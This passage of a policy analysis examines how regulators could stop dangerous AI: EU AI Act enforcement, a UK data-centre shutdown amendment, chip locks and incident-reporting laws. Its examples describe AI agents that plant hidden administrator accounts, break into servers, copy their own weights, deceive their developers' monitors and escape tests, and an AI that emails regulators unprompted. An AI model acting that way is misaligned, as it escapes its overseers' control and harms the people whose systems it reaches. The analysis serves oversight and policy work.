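If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to extend to the weights, the machines that host the model and anything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. This keeps the tests confidential but would make it harder for the provider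 to notice if someone stole the evaluators' credentials.

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to offer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that by May OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings with the Commission.

Finally, *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". The provider may have to:

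- comply with the Act's basic duties, such as documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

Read literally, the article requires more evidence for the second kind of measure than for the third, because only the second depends on an evaluation. A court would probably still expect stronger evidence for a recall, since proportionality is a general principle of EU law, but the article does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

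Although the Act calls these measures requests, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, mishandling an information request or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a large company, a fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. If a fifth of that revenue came from the EU, the fine would equal about 55 days of EU sales, so a provider that expected a withdrawal to last longer than that might find it cheaper to refuse and pay. The Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse. But Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments only in passing and sets no daily rate, whereas the US AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $20 million a day.

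### Commitments and the right to reply

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting information, access or a measure. In a dialogue about a measure, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer to reduce that risk, and the Commission can then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

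Commitments can produce a narrower fix than a regulator would have designed, because the provider knows its own model. But the provider also has a reason to offer a cheap fix that sounds adequate. The Commission has some protection against this, because it can reopen a case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the decision to close the case was based on misleading information.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Generally, only named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted file. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the EU treaties, a company can also ask the EU courts to annul a binding Commission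 decision and to suspend it while they consider the case.

The rules also let a company that builds products on someone else's model complain to the Commission about the provider. If the complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the company give its views before closing the proceedings without a fine. The articles on measures and fines give no similar role to a customer who loses access to a model.

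### An invented case, day by day

Suppose a provider hosts a coding agent that many European companies use. The agent sometimes creates hidden administrator accounts on the companies' servers so it can resume work later, which leaves 200 new openings for intruders every day. A member of the scientific panel receives evidence of this on day 0. The timings below are fairly optimistic guesses.

| Day | What happens | Who determines the wait |
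|---|---|---|
| 14 | The panel votes to send an alert | The panel |
| 21 | The AI Office asks the provider for its records | The AI Office |
| 35 | The provider replies that the problem is rare | The Commission, which set a two-week deadline |
| 42 | The AI Office consults the Board and requests access to the model | The AI Office and the Board |
| 77 | Experts finish their tests and confirm the problem | The experts, and the provider if it is slow to give access |
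| 84 | In a structured dialogue, the provider offers to stop the agent creating accounts | Both sides |
| 98 | The Commission makes the commitment binding | The Commission |

By day 98 the agent has created 19,600 hidden accounts, unless the provider has acted sooner. If the provider offers nothing, the Commission might instead request a restriction on day 98. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission might spend another month preparing preliminary findings and must then give the provider at least 21 days to reply, so a fine is unlikely before day 149.

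The law causes little of this delay. The Commission could skip the alert and the dialogue, or set a two-day deadline for the records. Most of the time goes on gathering evidence that would survive a challenge in court, and the same evidence shows whether blocking new sign-ups would be enough.

### Interim measures

The procedural rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. It has had this power since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

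In the invented case, the Commission might issue such an order on day 21, a week after the alert, when the agent would have created 4,200 accounts. It would first have to identify a rule that the provider seemed to have broken, perhaps by ignoring internal warnings about the accounts. The Commission might be unable to use this power against a provider that had followed every rule and had not foreseen the problem, however dangerous its model. It could still request a withdrawal under Article 93, which does not mention an infringement.

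The provision on interim measures sets no maximum duration and does not mention a hearing. But Article 94 of the Act gives providers procedural rights from EU product law, under which an authority that acts urgently without a hearing normally has to hold one soon afterwards. An expiry date like the one in the US FRONTIER Act would still be useful.

A provider could also argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the Act does not grant. The articles that authorise the procedural rules refer to arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, but do not mention emergency bans. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could fine the provider for the underlying infringement. It is unclear how the courts would rule, and a provider might well comply rather than go to court.

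So the Commission has a route that could work within days or weeks if officials prepared for it. No EU power would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which was over before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

### Withdrawing a hosted model or a downloaded one

The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as a measure to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as a measure to return, disable or take out of service a system that people already use. The Act has no separate definitions for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain exactly what withdrawal and recall mean for a model.

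Withdrawing a hosted model in a way that ended all supply in the EU would have almost the same effect as recalling it, because customers have nothing to return. A milder restriction might let the provider keep serving existing customers but not accept new ones.

The Commission's measure would cover only the EU market, so the provider could keep serving the rest of the world. Providers can establish where a customer is based more easily than they can verify each user's nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June, although some people would disguise their location. Limiting the measure to the EU makes it less disruptive but less protective, and the same would be true of an order limited to California.

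A provider that gives away a model's weights can still fall under these rules. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes the Act's definition of making a model available on the market, which covers commercial supply in the EU even if it is free. The Commission could therefore have the provider remove its download page for Europe. A recall could also work if the provider had licensed the weights to a few dozen known companies under contracts that let it demand deletion. If millions of strangers had downloaded the weights, the provider could only ask them to delete their copies.

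Article 93 also applies only to providers. If an unrelated company hosts a downloaded copy and sells access to it, a request to the original developer does not stop that service. To stop it, the authorities would have to show that the host had duties under the Act, or use their powers over the products built on the model.

### The Commission's record so far

By the end of July, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Both companies did so before the incidents became public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

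The first formal requests followed in late August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, so most of the requests were probably about transparency and copyright.

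In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission was also building secure environments where it could test models itself.

By October the dispute had moved to whether the Act applied to these incidents at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some legal experts say it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

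That interpretation is sensible as policy, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it may be hard to defend in court. Even if the courts accepted it, a company cannot withdraw a model it has never released, so the Commission would have to request changes to how the company runs its tests.

According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the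 Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Virkkunen also said that information requests always come first and that investigations could follow. This suggests that the October "investigation" had not gone beyond questions. Three months after its powers took effect, the Commission had announced no evaluation, measure or fine under these articles.

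That is slow for dealing with dangerous agents but normal for the Commission. Its guidance, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls informal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports that the Commission opened an investigation of Meta in 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and reached preliminary findings on scam advertising only in 2026. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, the Commission has fined three companies under that law since supervision began in 2023. It tells critics of its pace that its decisions have to survive in court.

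This is a good reason to take time over a fine, but an interim order needs only a prima facie case. Staffing may be the tighter limit. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models was small and that few independent evaluators were qualified to test those models. He cited a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

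## Switching off data centres and chips

If a developer refuses a shutdown order or has lost track of its own AI agents, someone else has to stop the computers running the AI. British parliamentarians have proposed letting ministers shut down whole data centres, and some American lawmakers want controls built into the chips.

### The British amendment

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed the power as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting essential computer systems. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how Sobel worked on the clause with a campaign group.

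The clause would not have created the power directly. It said that regulations "may confer on the Secretary of State powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use or deploy, in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system
- an AI system caused or contributed to this, with or without a person directing it
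- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

This trigger covers criminals who misuse a model, and the US AI Kill Switch Act mostly does not. But the trigger applies only after a compromise has happened, so a minister could not act merely because an agent had gained access to its own weights.

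Data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure channel open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises, a good idea that the US bill lacks. After a shutdown, an operator could not reopen until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. The clause lets the High Court cancel requirements or award compensation only when the minister uses separate enforcement powers against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that had followed the rules and thought the shutdown was a mistake would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review.

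The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the US order against Anthropic, and sent the bill to the House of Lords without it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version extended the duties to AI providers and set a maximum penalty of two years in prison for neglecting them. It also addressed a gap in Sobel's version, which covered only AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain, and so might not have covered an unreleased model that escaped from a test. Under the revised version, any AI system operating from a data centre could count as the cause of an emergency, but the minister could order an AI system shut down only if it was deployed on a substantial scale. To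 stop an unreleased model, the minister would have to shut down the whole data centre.

Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected it in September on the grounds that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others developed it abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Hale (2026) quotes a blunter form of the argument in the headline *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. In February, the government had also resisted AI-specific amendments on incident reporting because it wanted the bill to stay "technology-agnostic", as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records.

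The government's argument is right about models that run abroad, but it is less convincing about a system in a British data centre that is attacking British hospitals, because a minister could at least interrupt that attack.

In October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says it would give officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and by the end of November the bill had returned to the Commons for debate. Miller's *Cyber security* describes the agent clause as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller does not mention a power to shut anything down, so Sobel's idea for one seems to have failed in this bill. Sobel had also planned a separate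 AI Security Bill, which would effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI.

### What a data-centre shutdown stops

Suppose a company runs an AI agent from rented space in London, Dublin and Frankfurt. Each site normally handles 300 requests a second but can handle 450 in case another site fails. Each building also houses the machines of 190 unrelated customers, who have none anywhere else.

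| Buildings shut down | Requests the agent can still handle, out of 900 a second | Unrelated customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 |
| London | 900 | 190 |
| London and Dublin | 450 | 380 |
| All three | 0 | 570 |

Shutting down the London data centre cuts off 190 customers but leaves the agent running at full capacity, because the company's software sends London's traffic to the sites in Dublin and Frankfurt. Those sites have spare capacity in case of a fire, and a British minister would have no authority over them.

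Shutting all three buildings may not stop the agent for good either, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough rented machines could start it again elsewhere. If the weights fill one terabyte, someone can copy them over a link of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes.

The shutdown also does not reverse what the agent has already started. If it has sent 500 payment instructions to a bank, the bank will process them unless someone tells it not to. Programs the agent has installed on customers' servers will keep running. Cutting the power can make the clean-up harder, because it erases the machines' working memory, which might have shown investigators what the agent had done.

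In a real emergency, it would be hard to estimate how many bystanders a shutdown would affect. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the June debate, in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. She added that the government does not track how much its own departments depend on them. A minister might therefore order a data centre shut without knowing which public services run there.

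A data centre that one developer fills with its own AI chips is a much better target for a shutdown than a shared one. Shutting it down would cut off few outsiders and would stop a training run that depended on that site. In a shared building, it makes more sense for the operator to disconnect only the machines that run the agent, if anyone can identify them.

### Locks inside chips

Chip-level controls could work on individual processors wherever their owners have taken them. The mildest is a location check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. A smuggler could still defeat the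 check by extracting the key and using it in a computer close to the server.

An expiring licence can stop a chip, whereas a location check only shows officials where it is. The chip works only while its licence is valid, and the issuer can refuse to renew it. With 30-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly, a chip would run for 15 more days on average after officials stopped renewals. One-day licences would reduce this to half a day, but every chip that relied on the licence server would stop if the server failed for more than a day.

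A signed command can override a chip by disabling it remotely, while a licence constrains the chip by stopping it unless the licence is renewed. The command is faster because the chip stops on receiving it, but an operator could block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Disconnecting the chip would not defeat the licence, because the chip could not then renew it.

None of these controls is very selective about which software it stops. A chip performs much the same kinds of calculation for a dangerous agent as for a harmless one, so a lock on the chip would normally stop both. The controls also would not work on chips sold before the locks existed, unless the owners installed an update.

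The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill mainly targets smuggling to China. A location check is a milder control than a remote off switch, which the bill would not itself require, though it would have officials study further security mechanisms.

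Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objects to building in anything that could disable a chip remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hackers and hostile states would find and use such a mechanism. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off. But the danger is real, and British MPs raised it in the same debate as Sobel's clause. The chair of Parliament's national security committee cited hundreds of Chinese buses, imported by Norway and Denmark, that turned out to contain kill switches that could have disabled entire transport networks.

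Supporters of chip controls reply that such controls do not need a secret back door. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) made this case in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Engineers can publish the design for others to test, and a location check need not include any means of stopping the chip. This answers the objection to location checks well, but the objection to licences only partly, because whoever controls renewals can stop every chip that depends on them.

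Dividing that control would help. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and a renewal needs signatures from any three. A thief with one key could neither issue a licence nor block one, and no single government could shut down the chips. Three bodies acting together still could, so customers would have to trust them not to abuse the power.

### Open weights and the four-month lag

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and there is no list of the machines that run it. Officials could therefore use chip locks against it only if they found out which chips were running it. Smaller models can also run on ordinary computers that have no such lock.

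Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. This puts a rough limit on what shutting down a closed model can achieve. If *L* is the lag and the closed model has already been available for time *t*, the shutdown keeps its capability out of general reach for about

*L* − *t*.

People who want a new model's capability can probably download something similar about four months after its release. A government that stops the model after three days, as happened with Claude Fable 5, therefore gains nearly four months, while one that waits three months gains about one month.

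The estimate is an average for general capability, and a particular skill, such as writing software exploits, may spread faster or more slowly. The shutdown may lengthen the lag a little, because rivals can no longer train their models on the closed model's answers. But another company may offer the same capability through its own closed model well before an open-weight version appears, and officials would then have to restrict that model too.

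The delay is valuable if people use it to prepare. Suppose a new model can break into 10,000 important systems, and engineers can repair 2,000 of them a month. In four months, they could repair 8,000. A shutdown order without a plan for repairs would mostly postpone the attacks.

The case for continuing the order also weakens as open models catch up. In the calculation for the Anthropic order, *s* was the share of the damage that attackers could still do with other models. As *s* moves towards 1 during these four months, officials need increasingly strong evidence of danger to justify the same disruption, so they should review such an order well before the four months are up.

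### The cost of the widest measures

If an agent has spread to unknown machines in many countries, officials may consider measures that affect everyone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND considered shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. None of these options is dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage even if they worked.

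The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover gives some idea of the cost of losing computer systems. It closed the carmaker's factories for more than a month and cost the company and its suppliers an estimated £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. A national network shutdown would affect almost every company at once, along with card payments, hospitals and deliveries of food.

The British economy produces roughly £8 billion a day. A network shutdown that halved this output for ten days would cost about £40 billion, not counting any deaths. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an agent will cause a catastrophe. By the earlier rule for comparing wrongful and missed overrides, a shutdown that was certain to work would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than £360 billion. If the shutdown had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be £720 billion. It might well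 fail, because copies of the agent could survive on disconnected machines and resume when the network returned.

Cutting the electricity supply would be a poor substitute. Large data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, so homes and small businesses would lose power long before the AI did. The people managing the response also need electricity and communications, so they would have to arrange radios, meeting places and a way to restart the network before they switched anything off.

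## What AI developers must report, to whom and how fast

Officials can order a shutdown only if they learn that something has gone wrong, and the developer usually learns first. California and the EU therefore require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027 under its RAISE Act.

Reports can also inform later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for this purpose. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for certainty. A report that arrives after two weeks can still be good evidence, but by then it may be too late to stop an agent.

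### Five steps from incident to intervention

Reporting leads to an intervention only if five steps succeed: the developer notices the event, judges that the law covers it and sends a report, an official reads the report, and someone with the power to intervene does so. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, about 41% of incidents lead to no intervention (1 − 0.9⁵).

Developers can fail to notice an incident because they keep too few logs or because an agent has hidden what it did. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the reporting deadline from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has less to report. The law partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying such incidents, though each developer writes its own.

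The company's staff then decide whether the event crosses the legal threshold. An engineer may record it as a software bug and never mention it to the lawyers. New York has made the decision harder to put off. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the deadline can also run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

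A company may also decide not to report an incident. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns in less than an hour. Losing customers over a reported incident could cost it far more. A company that does report may give too little detail for the report to be useful. SB 53 specifies only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's list is the same, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. Neither list includes whether the danger is continuing, who else is exposed or who could stop the agent.

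SB 53 requires Cal OES, California's emergency services office, to review developers' reports but sets no deadline. The law also lets the office review reports from the public but doesn't require it to. Ziosi and colleagues say that early choices, including how to sort incident information, will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

Acting on a report is the weakest step in California, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to do anything. The office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that reports uncover without new AI-specific powers. This may well be true of a faulty medical product, which a regulator can already take off the market, but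 it is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has no obvious regulator in California. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission can request a model's withdrawal.

The California and New York legislatures may have expected different things from these reports. California's lawmakers wrote that reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The same sentence in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has only "monitor effectively".

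### The laws compared

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, which both laws define by whether a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. SB 53 also covers a company that has begun such a training run. A "large" frontier developer has annual revenue above $500 million as well. Both states require reports of four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
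- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

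The EU AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports. The second duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software.

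| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code | EU: Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same harms, without the code's addition |
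| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours on the same condition | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Recipient | Cal OES; for 24-hour reports, the police or another suitable authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for 24-hour reports, the police or a safety agency as well | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened |
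| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; officials may share reports within government | The office may share reports with other agencies | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |
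| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In effect 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |

Both states require frontier developers of any size to report, but they penalize only large ones for failing to do so. A small laboratory that has trained a very powerful model could therefore ignore the requirement with little legal risk.

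The code has a better system for updates than California or New York. Developers who sign it send a short first report, then a new one at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The two states allow developers to amend their reports when they learn more, but don't require it. The code's weakness is that companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still report without undue delay, but they can argue about how many days that means.

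Both states also require large developers to send regular summaries, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from using their models internally, even if no incident has happened. Officials who read these summaries will know something about models the public has never seen. California's public will learn much less, because Cal OES will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027. New York's equivalent begins in 2028.

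### An intrusion that harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased coding agent. The agent needs a file that isn't on the test machine, finds a password on a public website and uses it to log in to another company's server. It copies the file and stops. Nobody is hurt and the server keeps working, but the other company spends $40,000 on an investigation.

The developer does not have to report this in California. It has arguably lost control of its agent, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the $40,000 of damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. The developer would not have to report it in New York either, because the four kinds of incident are the same there.

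In the EU, the intrusion caused none of the harms that make an incident serious under the Act, unless the file contained personal data and copying it broke a law that protects fundamental rights. A developer that has signed the code would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks, within five days. The developer makes the initial decision about whether the breach was serious. It could also argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models, a question already disputed in real incidents. Article 73 would not apply even after it takes effect, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system.

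Small changes to the facts would alter these answers:

| What else the agent does | California | New York | Signatory of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No report | No report | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Disguises its activity to deceive the developer's monitors | 15 days, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
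| Copies its own weights to the server | No report | No report | 5 days |
| Disables hospital equipment, injuring a patient | 15 days, or 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | 72 hours, and a separate report within 24 hours if others are in imminent danger | 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible, otherwise 5 |

The reporting rules are hardest to defend when an agent's weights have been copied to a machine that the developer doesn't control, because nobody may be able to shut the agent down. Neither state requires a report until someone is hurt, unless the agent also deceived its developer. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the developer could also stay silent until the theft led to an injury.

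If an AI agent breaks into a server, the server's owner may have a duty to report it even when the agent's developer does not. Under EU data protection law, for example, a company normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator of a breach of personal data. But the company would probably report an unknown intruder, since only the developer could easily tell that the intruder was an AI agent.

### California's proposed changes

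California's November 2026 report, which also proposed the emergency shutdown order, proposes shortening the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. They would also have to report attempts to steal a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that the wider rules would cover loss-of-control events, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Developers would then probably have to report the harmless intrusion described above. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to write "full incident reporting" into law, according to CalMatters.

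The 24-hour deadline would change less than it seems to, because SB 53 already sets one for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The new deadline would presumably also cover dangers that threaten only property, such as an agent about to wipe a large bank's records.

The 48-hour deadline makes the most difference when developers notice incidents promptly. A developer that discovers an intrusion after one day must report it to the state by day 3 instead of day 16. If the developer takes 60 days to discover it, the report is due by day 62 instead of day 75, and an agent has had two months to act either way. Better monitoring would then save more time than a shorter deadline.

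Fast reporting also has drawbacks. Two days after discovery, engineers may not know whether a person or a model was responsible, and the people who could find out may still be trying to contain the damage. A brief first notice followed by a fuller report, as in the EU's code, would avoid most of these problems.

The duty to report attempted thefts needs a careful definition of "attempt". Large developers probably receive fraudulent emails every day from people who want access to their systems. If every email counted, Cal OES would receive thousands of reports and could easily miss a serious one. Lawmakers could limit the duty to attempts that got past at least one layer of security.

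### Employees and auditors

Employees can report problems that their company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

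This protection is strong, but it covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies. The protection would not cover a billing engineer who came across the intrusion in a log. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but it may help less with an event the company had no duty to report.

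Oddly, the special protection also leaves out disclosures to Cal OES, which collects the incident reports and accepts them from the public. It covers only disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee who used Cal OES's public form might have to rely on the general law. CalMatters says the November report proposes extending the protections to contractors and former employees, which would help people who feel able to speak only after they have left. Adding Cal OES to the list of recipients would be just as useful and very easy.

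Outside auditors depend less on the company for their careers, though they may still want its business. California has two new laws on them, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Governor of California describes AB 1405 as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The continuous testing proposed in November would begin during training, so auditors might find a dangerous model before its release.

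An auditor who tests the model but never sees the company's logs would miss the intrusion, because it happened outside the tests. The auditor would need continuous access to those logs, or at least a right to inspect them without warning. Companies may also ask auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, so lawmakers should make clear that these agreements cannot stop auditors from reporting to the state.

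### AI systems that report

An AI agent may have information about an incident before any person does. In the hypothetical intrusion, the agent could immediately report to its developer that it had used a password nobody gave it, and attach a record of every step. An agent that processes a company's safety records might also be the only one to detect fraud by the company's managers, and unlike an employee, it would not risk losing a salary by reporting them.

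AI models can themselves report suspected wrongdoing to regulators. In 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 had access to email and instructions to act boldly for the public good. When it found evidence, invented for the test, that a company was falsifying clinical trial data, it emailed federal regulators without being asked to.

The main danger is false alarms. A model might perform 10 million tasks a day, 10 of which involve a serious incident. If it reports nine of those 10 but also wrongly reports one in every 10,000 harmless tasks, it will send about 1,000 false reports a day, and fewer than 1% of its reports will be correct. Even if it wrongly reports only one harmless task in a million, slightly more than half of its reports will be false.

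A false report to the police or a regulator could harm an innocent person, and every report would disclose a customer's private work. The model often sees only a few documents, so it may mistake an accountant investigating a fraud for someone committing one. People could exploit this by planting evidence against a competitor where the model will find it. Developers also can't rely on a model to report that it is deceiving them, so they would need a separate system to watch it.

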